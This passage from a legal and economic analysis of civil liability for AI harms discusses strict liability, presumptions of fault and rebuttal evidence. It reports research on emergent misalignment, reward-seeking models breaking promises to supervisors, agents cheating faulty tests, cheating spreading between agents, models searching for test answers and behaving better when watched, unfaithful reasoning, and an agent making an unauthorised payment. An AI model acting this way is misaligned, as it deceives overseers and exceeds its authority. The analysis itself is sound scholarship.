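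*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), commissioned by the European Parliament, is the most systematic proposal. It recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator answerable to the victim. The operator would be whoever controls the system and profits from it, and could pass costs on to other companies in the supply chain. Bertolini argues that this would make rules on disclosure and rebuttable presumptions largely redundant. He particularly criticises the draft AI Liability Directive, under which claimants had to prove a good deal to gain a limited presumption, and thinks adopting it unchanged would have been worse than withdrawing it.

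Bertolini and Weil want strict liability for different reasons. Weil wants it to make developers act more safely, while Bertolini mainly wants victims to be compensated and sees no evidence that Europe's product liability rules have increased investment in safety. Their proposals therefore support each other less than they seem to. A rule that compensates people cheaply might be worth having even if it didn't change how developers behave.

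Strict liability would not end arguments about evidence either, because the user who took a wrong dose would still have to prove that it caused the illness. Weil also helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, which would make a developer liable without fault if its system did something that would be a tort for a human. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen the conduct. In Weil's example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended, so the bill also contains a rebuttable presumption that the AI system had whatever state of mind a court would infer from the same conduct by a human.

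### Systems that have to disappoint someone

Philipp Hacker, a German law professor who assessed the draft AI Liability Directive for the European Parliament in 2024, thinks no single liability rule can suit every AI system. Some systems should never cause harm. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist or a surgical robot that cuts an artery has failed, so strict liability is reasonable. Other systems have to disadvantage some people to work. A credit-scoring program is supposed to turn down people who are unlikely to repay, and a recruitment program has to reject most applicants for a popular job. For these systems, Hacker would impose liability only when something has gone wrong, such as unlawful discrimination or a breach of duty.

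Suppose a lender's program turns down 300 of 1,000 applicants. Under strict liability for every disadvantage, the lender would owe money to all 300, including those who could never have repaid. Courts need a way to identify the applicants the program treated wrongly, and a presumption can help. Having to compensate everyone who is turned down is a serious problem for Bertolini's proposal if "high-risk" means what it does in the EU's AI Act, because the Act's list includes credit scoring and recruitment. Strict liability would then cover systems that cannot avoid disadvantaging people, but not most general chat assistants.

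Hacker's division is useful, though some systems fall on both sides of it. A program that looks for tumours in scans can miss fewer only by raising more false alarms, which send healthy people for biopsies. Nobody wants either error, but the hospital has to accept some of both.

### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection to general strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its system does while receiving only part of the benefit, so it might withdraw something that does much more good than harm. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. To use invented figures, suppose answering these questions earns the developer $1 million a year, is worth a further $20 million to users and causes $3 million of harm. The net benefit is $18 million, but a strictly liable developer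 would lose $2 million, so it would do better to refuse. Under negligence, it could keep answering as long as it took reasonable care.

Weil answers that developers should pay for harm and that the outside benefits should be subsidised separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision. A developer that receives $10 million for building useful AI keeps the money whether or not its model discusses medicines, and still saves $2 million by refusing. Only a subsidy for answers about medicines would work, and no government could sensibly set a separate subsidy for each thing a general-purpose model does.

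The objection is strongest when the people who benefit do not pay. Customers who value advice about medicines may pay more for it, which would let the developer cover some of the damages. Tests found Google's summaries to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and Schneier accepts that liability might be devastating for them. He would be happy if it forced Google to make harmful errors exceedingly rare. Google may instead stop summarising difficult subjects, which would hurt everyone who used those summaries sensibly.

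The economist Joshua Gans has modelled the trade-off for cybersecurity, where attackers, defenders and ordinary businesses all buy the same AI service. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), the best level of liability must take into account the productive users it shuts out, and compensation can weaken victims' defences. In his model, if one company has a monopoly and access to cybersecurity is fixed, partial liability can be right but full liability never is, as long as the service is worth providing.

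These arguments do not count against every kind of strict liability. Ramakrishnan concedes that his objection would largely not apply to a rule limited to clear malfunctions, because a clear malfunction is good evidence of carelessness anyway. The Rhode Island bill is also limited, covering only conduct that would be wrongful if a human did it.

He has a separate objection for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion in damage, and can choose between three levels of safety spending. The expected costs follow from his figures:

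| Safety spending | Risk of catastrophe | Expected cost to a strictly liable developer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Because the developer cannot lose more than it owns, the cheapest option is the best one for it, though the worst for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a reason to spend more, because a careful developer may escape liability. The same is true when the developer has the burden of proving its care. This reason is enough to justify the middle option, since spending $50 million to escape liability is better than an expected cost of $60 million. It is not enough to justify the most expensive option, because spending $200 million to avoid a cost of $60 million would make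 no commercial sense, even if a jury were certain to excuse the developer.

Weil would deal with bankruptcy by requiring insurance and awarding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying such a system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million. The method depends on near misses happening before any catastrophe and on juries being able to estimate the odds. It would also meet a constitutional obstacle, because the punitive award is 200 times the compensation and the Supreme Court has held that few awards much above nine times will satisfy due process.

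### A presumption that no one can rebut

If the law presumes fault whenever an abnormal failure rate appears, and allows no rebuttal, every developer with such a rate is liable for the resulting harm, whether or not it was at fault. In *Turner Elkhorn*, the Court likewise treated an irrebuttable presumption according to its effect rather than its label.

The two rules still differ in scope. The presumption amounts to strict liability only in months when the trigger has been met. A user who took a wrong dose in any other month would have to prove fault, even if the injury were identical. Unlike strict liability, the presumption would also label the developer careless, which could damage its reputation even if it had been very careful.

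A presumption can also be rebuttable in law but not in practice, if courts demand an explanation of the model's behaviour that nobody can give. Suppose that careful developers succeed in rebutting it with probability *r*, careless ones with probability *s*, and the claim is worth *L*. Apart from any accidents it prevents, care is then worth:

(*r* − *s*) × *L*

For a claim of $1 million, with *r* at 70 per cent and *s* at 20 per cent, taking care reduces a developer's expected liability by $500,000. If nobody can rebut the presumption, taking care doesn't reduce liability for a given claim, and the developer can save money only by having fewer accidents, as under strict liability. The same is true if careless developers rebut the presumption as often as careful ones, except that some victims then go uncompensated by chance.

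A presumption that is practically impossible to rebut is worse than open strict liability in one respect, because both sides still pay experts to argue about a question that doesn't affect the outcome. Traynor made much the same complaint in the exploding bottle case, where he called it "needlessly circuitous" to keep negligence as the official basis of a claim while making manufacturers pay without it. If careful developers cannot rebut a presumption more often than careless ones, a legislature that wants developers to pay should openly make them strictly liable.

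## Does a statistical anomaly show that anyone was at fault?

A presumption of fault is also hard to defend if careful developers trigger it about as often as careless ones. To go from 320 reports to ordering the developer to compensate a sick user, a court has to find that the assistant really changed, that the change made this user ill, and that the developer was careless.

### Whether the assistant got worse

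If users report harm independently of one another and the underlying rate stays constant, the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically stray from their average, is then the square root of the average. The rise, in standard deviations, is:

(320 − 200) / √200 = 120 / 14.1 ≈ 8.5

If 200 reports a month is a long-run average, chance alone would produce a rise to 320 less than once in a trillion months. If the developer has only one earlier month to compare, both figures are uncertain and the gap falls to 120 / √520, or 5.3 standard deviations, which is still far too large for chance. But reports are not independent, because one bad answer that spreads on social media can prompt dozens of people to complain. If past months had typically strayed from the average by 40 reports, the rise would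 be only 3 standard deviations. A court would therefore want a year or two of monthly figures to see how much reports normally vary.

Even if chance does not explain a rise in reports, the assistant may be no worse than before. Suppose it gives 10,000 harmful answers every month, and 2 per cent of the people who receive one report it. If the update also made the report button easier to find, so that 3.2 per cent now report, the total rises from 200 to 320 although the number of harmful answers is the same. An increase in new users who ask about medicines could also raise the total without the assistant getting worse.

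Researchers who measure misbehaviour in the laboratory have similar trouble. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that in one well-known experiment the rate of bad answers was 20 per cent on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards as interesting, but only 6 per cent on the 48 they had chosen in advance. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover from bad training almost at once, but the researchers found that the length of the training answers explained most of the recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour may misbehave in entirely different ways. It uses harmless training data as a control and measures lost ability separately, so that a model that has only become less competent does not count as misaligned.

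### False alarms

The assistant's jump is far too large to be a false alarm, but a law would need a general trigger, and smaller jumps often happen by chance. Suppose a developer tracks 1,000 categories of harm and flags any whose monthly count is so high that chance would produce it only 1 per cent of the time. Even if the underlying rates of harm stay the same, the developer will see about ten flags a month, or 120 a year. A claimant's lawyer who obtains the full table of counts can choose whichever flag suits the case.

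A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real increases in small categories, which may include the gravest harms. To have only a 1 per cent chance of any false alarm in a given month, the developer would have to test each category at the 0.001 per cent level. A category that normally gets 200 reports would then need about 265 to be flagged, and the assistant's 320 is well above that. A category that normally gets four reports would need 16, compared with ten under the looser threshold, and even a trebling of the true rate would usually go unnoticed.

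Requiring the rise to last for two months would work better. At the 1 per cent level, chance alone would produce two consecutive flags for the same category only about once a year across all 1,000 categories. The harm would continue for another month before the presumption applied, but a regulator could order a temporary restriction in the meantime.

### Whether the update harmed this user

The earlier figure of 37.5 per cent, the update's share of the 320 cases, comes from a general formula. If harm becomes *R* times as frequent, the share of cases due to the change is:

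(*R* − 1) / *R*

A claimant who relies on the totals alone therefore needs the rate to have more than doubled.

This calculation assumes that the update only added errors. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, gives the example of a hospital where an AI tool cuts the share of wrong cancer diagnoses from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Because machines and people make different mistakes, doctors might have correctly diagnosed almost all the patients in the 5 per cent. The tool would then have harmed those patients even though it helped patients overall.

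An update can also fix some errors while introducing others. Suppose this one corrected the errors behind 100 of the usual 200 reports and introduced new errors that led to 220. The total is still 320, but the update is now responsible for 69 per cent of the cases. So if the update caused the whole rise, it is responsible for at least 37.5 per cent of the cases, but the exact share cannot be worked out from monthly totals. Selbst asks how a court could tell whether an injury came from a system's excess errors or would also have been caused by a sound system, and finds no obvious principled answer.

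He is right about totals, but the reports can also be divided by type of error. Suppose that 90 of the 320 involve confusion between two medicines with similar names, and that a normal month has ten of these. For a user affected by that confusion, the chance that the update was responsible is 80 / 90, or 89 per cent. The other 230 reports would normally number 190, so for everyone else the chance is 40 / 230, or 17 per cent. A presumption of causation would therefore be fair to the developer in the 90 cases but usually wrong in the other 230.

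### How often careful developers have bad months

Suppose now that the update did cause the illness. The court still has to decide how likely it is that the developer was careless, given that an anomaly followed the release. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer once three other probabilities are known. Assume that developers test 10 per cent of releases carelessly and that half of those releases show an anomaly. If *f* is the share of carefully tested releases that also show one, then:

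P(careless, given an anomaly) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × *f*)

| Share of careful releases with an anomaly (*f*) | Careless releases with an anomaly, per 1,000 releases | Careful releases with an anomaly, per 1,000 releases | Chance that the developer was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 5.6% | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2% | 50 | 18 | 74% |

At 10 per cent, a presumption of carelessness would be wrong in nearly two cases out of three. At 2 per cent, it would be right in nearly three out of four. Two people could agree about how many developers are careless and how often carelessness leads to trouble, and still disagree about the presumption because they have different values of *f* in mind. (The other assumptions matter too. If developers tested 30 per cent of releases carelessly, the chance of carelessness would be 68 per cent even with *f* at 10 per cent.)

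Nobody seems to have published a figure for *f* for commercial AI releases. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding that harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent in one common type of model. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, describes fine-tuning on two sets of unusual but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Afterwards, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 per cent) and 47 of 1,039 (4.52 per cent) counted as misaligned, about the rate another team found after training a model on deliberately bad code.

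OpenAI researchers had reached a similar result the year before in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where they fine-tuned models on human-written data, some of it malicious. The models trained on malicious data scored only slightly worse than those trained on the harmless equivalents, and not consistently. This was partly because the training had left the models somewhat incoherent, and some of their garbled answers happened to look malicious.

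None of these percentages can go into the table, because they measure how many of a model's answers went wrong, while *f* is the share of careful releases after which something abnormal happens. The experiments also left out the tests that a careful developer would run before release, which should catch some of the problems. Still, the results make it hard to assume that *f* is tiny, because blameless training can clearly change how a model behaves. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure only when it exceeds the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. A legal trigger could include a similar allowance, though someone would first have to measure the drift.

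### Planes, crab boats and forgotten precautions

Courts have long made rough guesses about *f* when they decide whether an accident is itself evidence of negligence under res ipsa loquitur. In *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, Grady (1994) explains which accidents courts treat as signs of negligence, and why.

Grady distinguishes between having a good precaution and remembering to use it. An airline does not need the strongest possible cargo door, because courts weigh the cost of a better door against the accidents it would prevent. But someone also has to inspect the door before every flight, and over a career even a sensible inspector will forget once or twice. Grady calls this kind of inadvertent lapse a compliance error, and courts usually treat it as negligence however good the person's record is. In one case, a roller coaster worker failed to brake a single car at a bend, and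 the court held that the omission was negligent in itself. Judges are strict partly because they can't tell a lapse that any reasonable person would occasionally make from one that reflects bad habits.

An accident is strong evidence of negligence when compliance errors are common compared with accidents that reasonable care would not prevent. Grady compares two disappearances in good weather. When an airliner vanished on its way from Alaska to Seattle, the court let the passengers' families rely on the accident alone. When a crab boat sank, the court held there was not enough evidence of negligence. The airliner had a great deal of safety equipment, which prevented most accidents that would otherwise have been unavoidable, but people had to check, maintain and watch it. The boat had little equipment to neglect, and the sea could sink it without anyone being at fault.

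Paradoxically, the activities with the most safety equipment therefore produce the strongest cases of negligence. The inference also changes as a technology matures. Early aircraft crashed for many reasons, so a crash was weak evidence of negligence. Radar then prevented many of those crashes but gave pilots a screen they could forget to check, so a crash became stronger evidence of negligence. If a computer later monitors the screen, the inference may weaken again, provided the computer prevents more lapses than unavoidable accidents.

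If training changes a model in a way that no known test would have revealed, the resulting harm is weak evidence that the developer was careless. But large developers also rely on people to run test suites on each update, read alerts and seal test environments. The break-ins of 2026 involved lapses of this sort at both Anthropic and OpenAI. On Grady's account, an anomaly should become stronger evidence of negligence as developers add safeguards of this kind, so the inference would be strongest against the developers that add the most.

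His account also affects the assumption that developers test 10 per cent of releases carelessly. A developer that ran its medicines test on 49 updates and forgot it on the fiftieth would be careful by most standards, but a court would probably find it negligent for that lapse. If single lapses count, the share of careless releases may be well above 10 per cent, and the presumption would be right more often.

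### Errors that are certain in total

Negligence law generally makes people pay only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Selbst applies this to people who use AI tools to make decisions, such as doctors. A doctor may know that a tool gets 5 per cent of its diagnoses wrong but have no way of telling which ones, since the point of the tool is to find patterns that doctors can't see. If using the tool was reasonable, a court can either hold the doctor strictly liable for errors that no amount of care would have caught, or leave the patient without compensation.

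The usual legal tests do not solve this problem. Courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and misdiagnosis is a foreseeable harm from a diagnostic tool. Selbst accepts this but thinks negligence still fails in practice, because knowing that some patients will be harmed does not help a doctor protect a particular patient. He concludes that where injuries are statistically certain, compensation should probably not depend on fault.

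The argument is a stronger defence for a doctor than for a developer. The developer of the invented assistant can measure how often doses are wrong, compare the new version with the old one, and withdraw the update if the rate rises, all without predicting which user will get a wrong dose. The first bad month may not have been anyone's fault, but the 320 reports gave the developer notice. If it does nothing and a second bad month follows, that is much better evidence of carelessness.

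Selbst was writing in 2020, when AI products had narrow purposes, and he did not expect them to cause unforeseen kinds of harm. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go with a move no human would have made. The move was surprising, but the program was still playing Go. Phoning in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a quite different sense. The break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models searched for the answers to their test, is more like the bomb threat. Selbst anticipated that more general systems might raise this difficulty, and suggested that knowing a system could do anything might, paradoxically, widen what counts as foreseeable.

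### Behaviour that researchers have already described

Legal writers disagree about whether developers can foresee emergent behaviour. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that emergent actions leave developers little ability to foresee harm, but *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) calls one common failure, the invention of facts and legal cases, a foreseeable engineering risk. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Lior's intermediate position that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when particular instances are not. The paper agrees that this helps establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how to divide fault when several parties contributed.

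Lior's distinction fits the evidence on emergent misalignment quite well. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people when answering unrelated questions, although the training data contained no instruction to do so. Other teams have since reproduced the effect many times. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent on unrelated prompts for three models fine-tuned in medicine, finance and sport. A developer that fine-tunes a model on flawed data in late 2026 can hardly call broad misbehaviour unimaginable.

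Predicting a particular case is much harder. Chen and colleagues built a set of more than 5,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a given model would develop a given fault after training on a given dataset. Half the answers were yes, and strong AI models asked directly for forecasts did about as well as guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent. The best method, which had an AI model inspect the dataset and combined its ratings with past failure rates, was right 69.7 per cent of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help to predict its behaviour afterwards, while *An Emergent Mirage* found no internal signal that consistently predicted when the misbehaviour would begin.

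A developer can prevent some failures it cannot predict, though. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of their runs. The models generally learned the task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping the training early avoided it completely while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. In the other two, stopping early kept 75 and 87 per cent. If a published precaution sacrifices this little of what a model learns, a developer that ignores it has a weak defence, whether or not it could have predicted the misalignment.

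Reward-seeking is a harder problem. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader (the program that scores its work) will reward, even if its developer wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The researchers trained copies on invented documents, some stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task and others that it rewarded honesty. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

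| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to increase as developers train models more heavily in this way. Some of them work for OpenAI, so OpenAI, at least, has been warned. That could matter in court. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American product liability law lets claimants use a company's own safety reports to prove what it knew. But Højmark and colleagues offer no reliable fix, and they warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on safety tests because it is good at working out what the tests reward. Careful developers could then release such models after thorough testing, which would raise *f*.

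Ordinary tests can also miss cheating that spreads between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A developer that tested its agents one at a time would have found only the 7 per cent rate.

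Vaid recommends testing agents in groups, so a developer that still tests them only singly will find it harder to claim surprise. But the developer may not be the only one at fault. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated before they had seen anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A deployer could easily write such a sentence without realising that it would encourage cheating. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. That could help a claimant argue that a safer design was available, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

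Foreseeability is the easiest thing for the user who took a wrong dose to prove, because every developer knows that assistants sometimes get doses wrong. It is much less clear that reasonable testing would have caught the fault in this update. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3.2 reports per million conversations, a developer would have to run more than 20 million ordinary conversations before release. A few thousand questions about medicines might reveal the same fault, but only the developer's files would show whether it asked them.

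## What evidence could a developer produce in rebuttal?

The same files could also clear the developer by showing that the assistant had not got worse, that the update did not cause this user's illness, or that the developer had taken reasonable care. Credible evidence is enough to rebut a presumption, but under a reversed burden the evidence also has to convince the court.

The evidence must also address the specific fact the law presumes. A perfect testing record may rebut a presumption of carelessness, but it does not rule out that the update harmed this user.

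### Correcting the count

A change in what people ask is the easiest to correct for. Suppose a million of the assistant's conversations in a normal month are about medicines, and all 200 reports come from them. If a flu season raises the number of those conversations to 1.6 million, the old rate would produce 320 reports. The claimant's expert can check this once the court has ordered the developer to disclose the counts.

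A change in how people report harm is harder to correct for, because the developer has to examine the assistant's answers rather than just the reports. Suppose that about 1 per cent of answers about medicines are harmful in a normal month, and that only 2 per cent of the people who get a harmful answer report it. The developer could randomly sample 5,000 of these conversations from each month and ask pharmacists to mark the answers without telling them which month each came from. The pharmacists should find about 50 harmful answers in the sample from before the update. If the assistant got worse in line with the reports, they should find about 80 in the later sample. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons. If the update only made the report button easier to find, they should find about 50 again.

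Developers usually choose such a correction after seeing the problem, which weakens it as evidence. A developer could try adjusting for new users, new countries, the season, the button and a newspaper story, and present whichever adjustment makes the rise disappear. A court should give more weight to a method that the developer wrote down before the update. Even an accurate correction can fail to excuse the developer. If the developer had started advertising the assistant as a health adviser, it would have caused the extra questions about medicines itself.

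### Running the conversation again

If an AI developer has kept the old version of its model, it can give the user's conversation to both the old and new versions and compare the answers. This comes close to showing what would have happened without the change. A gas company can test a neighbour's water before it drills, but it cannot observe what would have happened to the water if it had not drilled.

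To do this, the developer needs a copy of each version of the model and a log of everything the model received, including the user's messages, the deployer's standing instructions, any earlier conversations the assistant drew on, any search results and the settings. Keeping the copies is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. If the developer records a digital fingerprint of the file at release, an expert can later confirm that nobody has altered it.

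Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose the developer runs the conversation 1,000 times on each version. If the old version gives the wrong dose in a share *q*₀ of the runs and the new version in a larger share *q*₁, the share of the risk due to the update is:

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) / *q*₁

| Wrong doses in 1,000 runs, old version | Wrong doses in 1,000 runs, new version | Share due to the update |
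|---|---|---|
| 900 | 950 | 5% |
| 300 | 480 | 37.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 95% |

The subtraction separates the effect of the update from luck. If both versions gave the wrong dose in 300 runs, the user might well have avoided the wrong dose on another try, but the update would have made no difference.

The monthly totals gave the same figure, 37.5 per cent, for everyone. A rerun gives a figure for this user's question, so it can help or hurt the developer far more than the totals can. The results in the top row would give the developer a good answer on causation, while those in the bottom row would support the user's case.

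The developer should rerun the conversation in the whole product, not just the model, because a rerun is weaker evidence if its setup differs from the one the user had. Researchers normally test models through an API, a connection for programs, while most people use a chat window with its own instructions and settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares how consistently models perform in the two settings when researchers repeat a test. On one set of common-sense questions, repeat runs of GPT-5.4 Thinking agreed 95.9 per cent of the time through the API but only 77.5 per cent of the time in the chat interface. The gap was much smaller on most other tests.

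Small changes in wording matter less than they used to, at least in simple tasks. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose between a fixed number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, the fixed amount that a model valued as highly as the gamble hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.034 tokens, compared with 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Rewording the question also made almost no difference to those three models' answers. But choosing between gambles is very different from giving medical advice, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such choices may not predict what models do in more realistic settings.

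Reruns also avoid some of the difficulty of explaining what happened inside the model. In a hypothetical case from Fernández Llorca and colleagues, a street-cleaning robot hits a pram parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The cause might be wrong labels in the training data, bad light, the weather or a deliberate attack, and finding a correlation with one of these would not rule out the others. If the robot had recorded what its cameras saw, an expert could replay the recording with the banner replaced. If the robot then stopped in time, the test would show that the banner made the difference, but not whose mistake left the robot unable to handle it.

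Logs can also show what people did. *Acting with AI* discusses a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The log would show whether the man had a real chance to approve the payment, or had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend his money. In the assistant's case, it would show whether the user failed to mention another medicine and whether the deployer had switched off a warning. Medical records and doctors would be needed to establish whether the user took the dose and whether it caused the illness, because the log would not show either.

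### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

A developer might also offer the reasoning that the model wrote before it answered, as evidence of why it gave that answer. This reasoning can leave out what actually determined the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but newer ones may not always reveal what influenced them either.

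Examining a model's internals is not yet a reliable substitute for evidence of how it behaves. *Acting with AI* argues that research on interpreting neural networks cannot support the conclusions a court would need to draw from it, and prefers the log of what the system received and did. This is sensible for a dispute over a single answer. A developer that has rerun each version of the model 1,000 times has much less need to explain why the versions differ.

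### What a clean test proves

To rebut a presumption of carelessness, the developer would start with the tests it ran before release. Suppose a version passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

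(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show a failure rate below 2 per million, the developer needs about 1.5 million trials without a failure. A product with a true rate of 1 per million is below that threshold, but would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 1.5 million trials without a failure. After a single failure, the developer would need about 2.4 million trials in total to support the same claim.

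However, the assistant's 2 per million is a rate of reports, and a test counts harmful answers. On the assumptions used above, the developer can make the task much easier by testing the right thing:

| What the developer measures | Rate in a normal month | Clean trials needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, from all conversations | 2 per million | 1.5 million |
| Harmful answers, in all conversations | 100 per million | 30,000 |
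| Harmful answers, in conversations about medicines | 1 per cent | About 300 |

If a developer knew which subject the harm came from, it therefore can't excuse itself by arguing that the harm was too rare to test for. But the 300 trials only establish a rate below 1 per cent. Testing for an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers about medicines, such as recommending ten times the safe dose for a baby, would take about 30,000 trials.

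These figures assume that the trials resemble real use. A pharmacist writing test questions will probably name the medicine correctly and give the patient's weight, while a parent with a feverish child may do neither. Real conversations from earlier months make better tests, if the developer may lawfully use them. The trials must also be independent. Asking 300 questions 5,000 times each produces 1.5 million answers but tests only 300 questions, and the repetition adds almost nothing if the model always gives the same answer to a given question.

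Someone also has to mark the answers, and 1.5 million are too many for people to read. If the developer marks them with another AI model that catches only 80 per cent of harmful answers, the developer needs about 1.9 million trials with none flagged to support the same claim. The claimant's expert should therefore ask how often the marking model is wrong, and mark a sample by hand.

A high average score can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and all the questions in a family. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had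 got wrong, and most of the remaining errors concerned images, so the figures do not measure how often an assistant gets doses wrong. But a developer that reports 97 per cent on its medicines test should also have to report how often the assistant gave the right dose every time, however the user worded the question.

Models may also behave better in tests than in use. Research by Apollo Research and OpenAI in 2025 found evidence that models misbehave less when they recognise that they are being tested. A model would probably make an ordinary mistake about a dose in either setting, but for more serious misconduct, such as deception and rule-breaking, a clean test before release may be poor evidence of what the model does afterwards. The developer should compare the test results with a sample of real conversations, and a court should be suspicious if the model behaves much worse in the real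 ones.

A developer also chooses which test results to show. If the new version passed thirty-seven of forty sets of tests, the three failures may matter most, so the developer's rebuttal should include every test of that version, with dates.

### Warnings and safer alternatives

Tests before release do not excuse a developer that ignored harmful behaviour reported afterwards. The developer needs a dated record of when the first reports came in, who read them and what they decided. The dates could be crucial to an individual claim. A slow response cannot have caused the illness if the user took the wrong dose on the second day after the update, but if it happened on the twenty-eighth day, the developer has to explain why nobody had acted on several hundred reports.

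A developer that quickly reverses an update after harmful behaviour appears has good evidence of care. American federal courts do not let claimants use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, so developers have one less reason to delay. The rule does not exclude emails in which staff discussed reports of the behaviour before the repair.

The developer may also have to show that it had no safer feasible design. Since the claimant can point to the old version, the developer would need evidence that going back would have done more harm than good, perhaps because the new version is much better at telling people when they need an ambulance. The claimant can still suggest keeping the new version but checking every dose against a medicines database, and the developer would need evidence that it had tried this or had a good reason not to.

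*Operational Agency* proposes using a system's safety architecture, meaning the limits and checks built into it, as a proxy for the developer's standard of care. These are easier for an expert to inspect than a trained model is. But a filter may not work, so the developer should produce its results as well as its design.

### What following a standard proves

A developer may want to show that it followed a recognised technical standard, but this helps less than many companies hope. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys American decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms. Compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, and breaking one was rarely enough by itself to make a company liable. Courts often debated whether the standard would help a jury or mislead it.

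The classic case concerns two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm in 1928. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. An AI developer that tests as little as its competitors do could likewise be held responsible.

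Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to carry even less authority than older ones, because standards bodies are writing them before there is much experience of accidents. They think courts will mainly use them to support expert testimony and to show which precautions were feasible. This is a reasonable prediction rather than an established rule, since their survey covers fairly few reported cases. A standard's subject and date also matter. A cybersecurity standard has little to do with doses, and a standard that appeared after the update is weak evidence of what the developer should have done before it.

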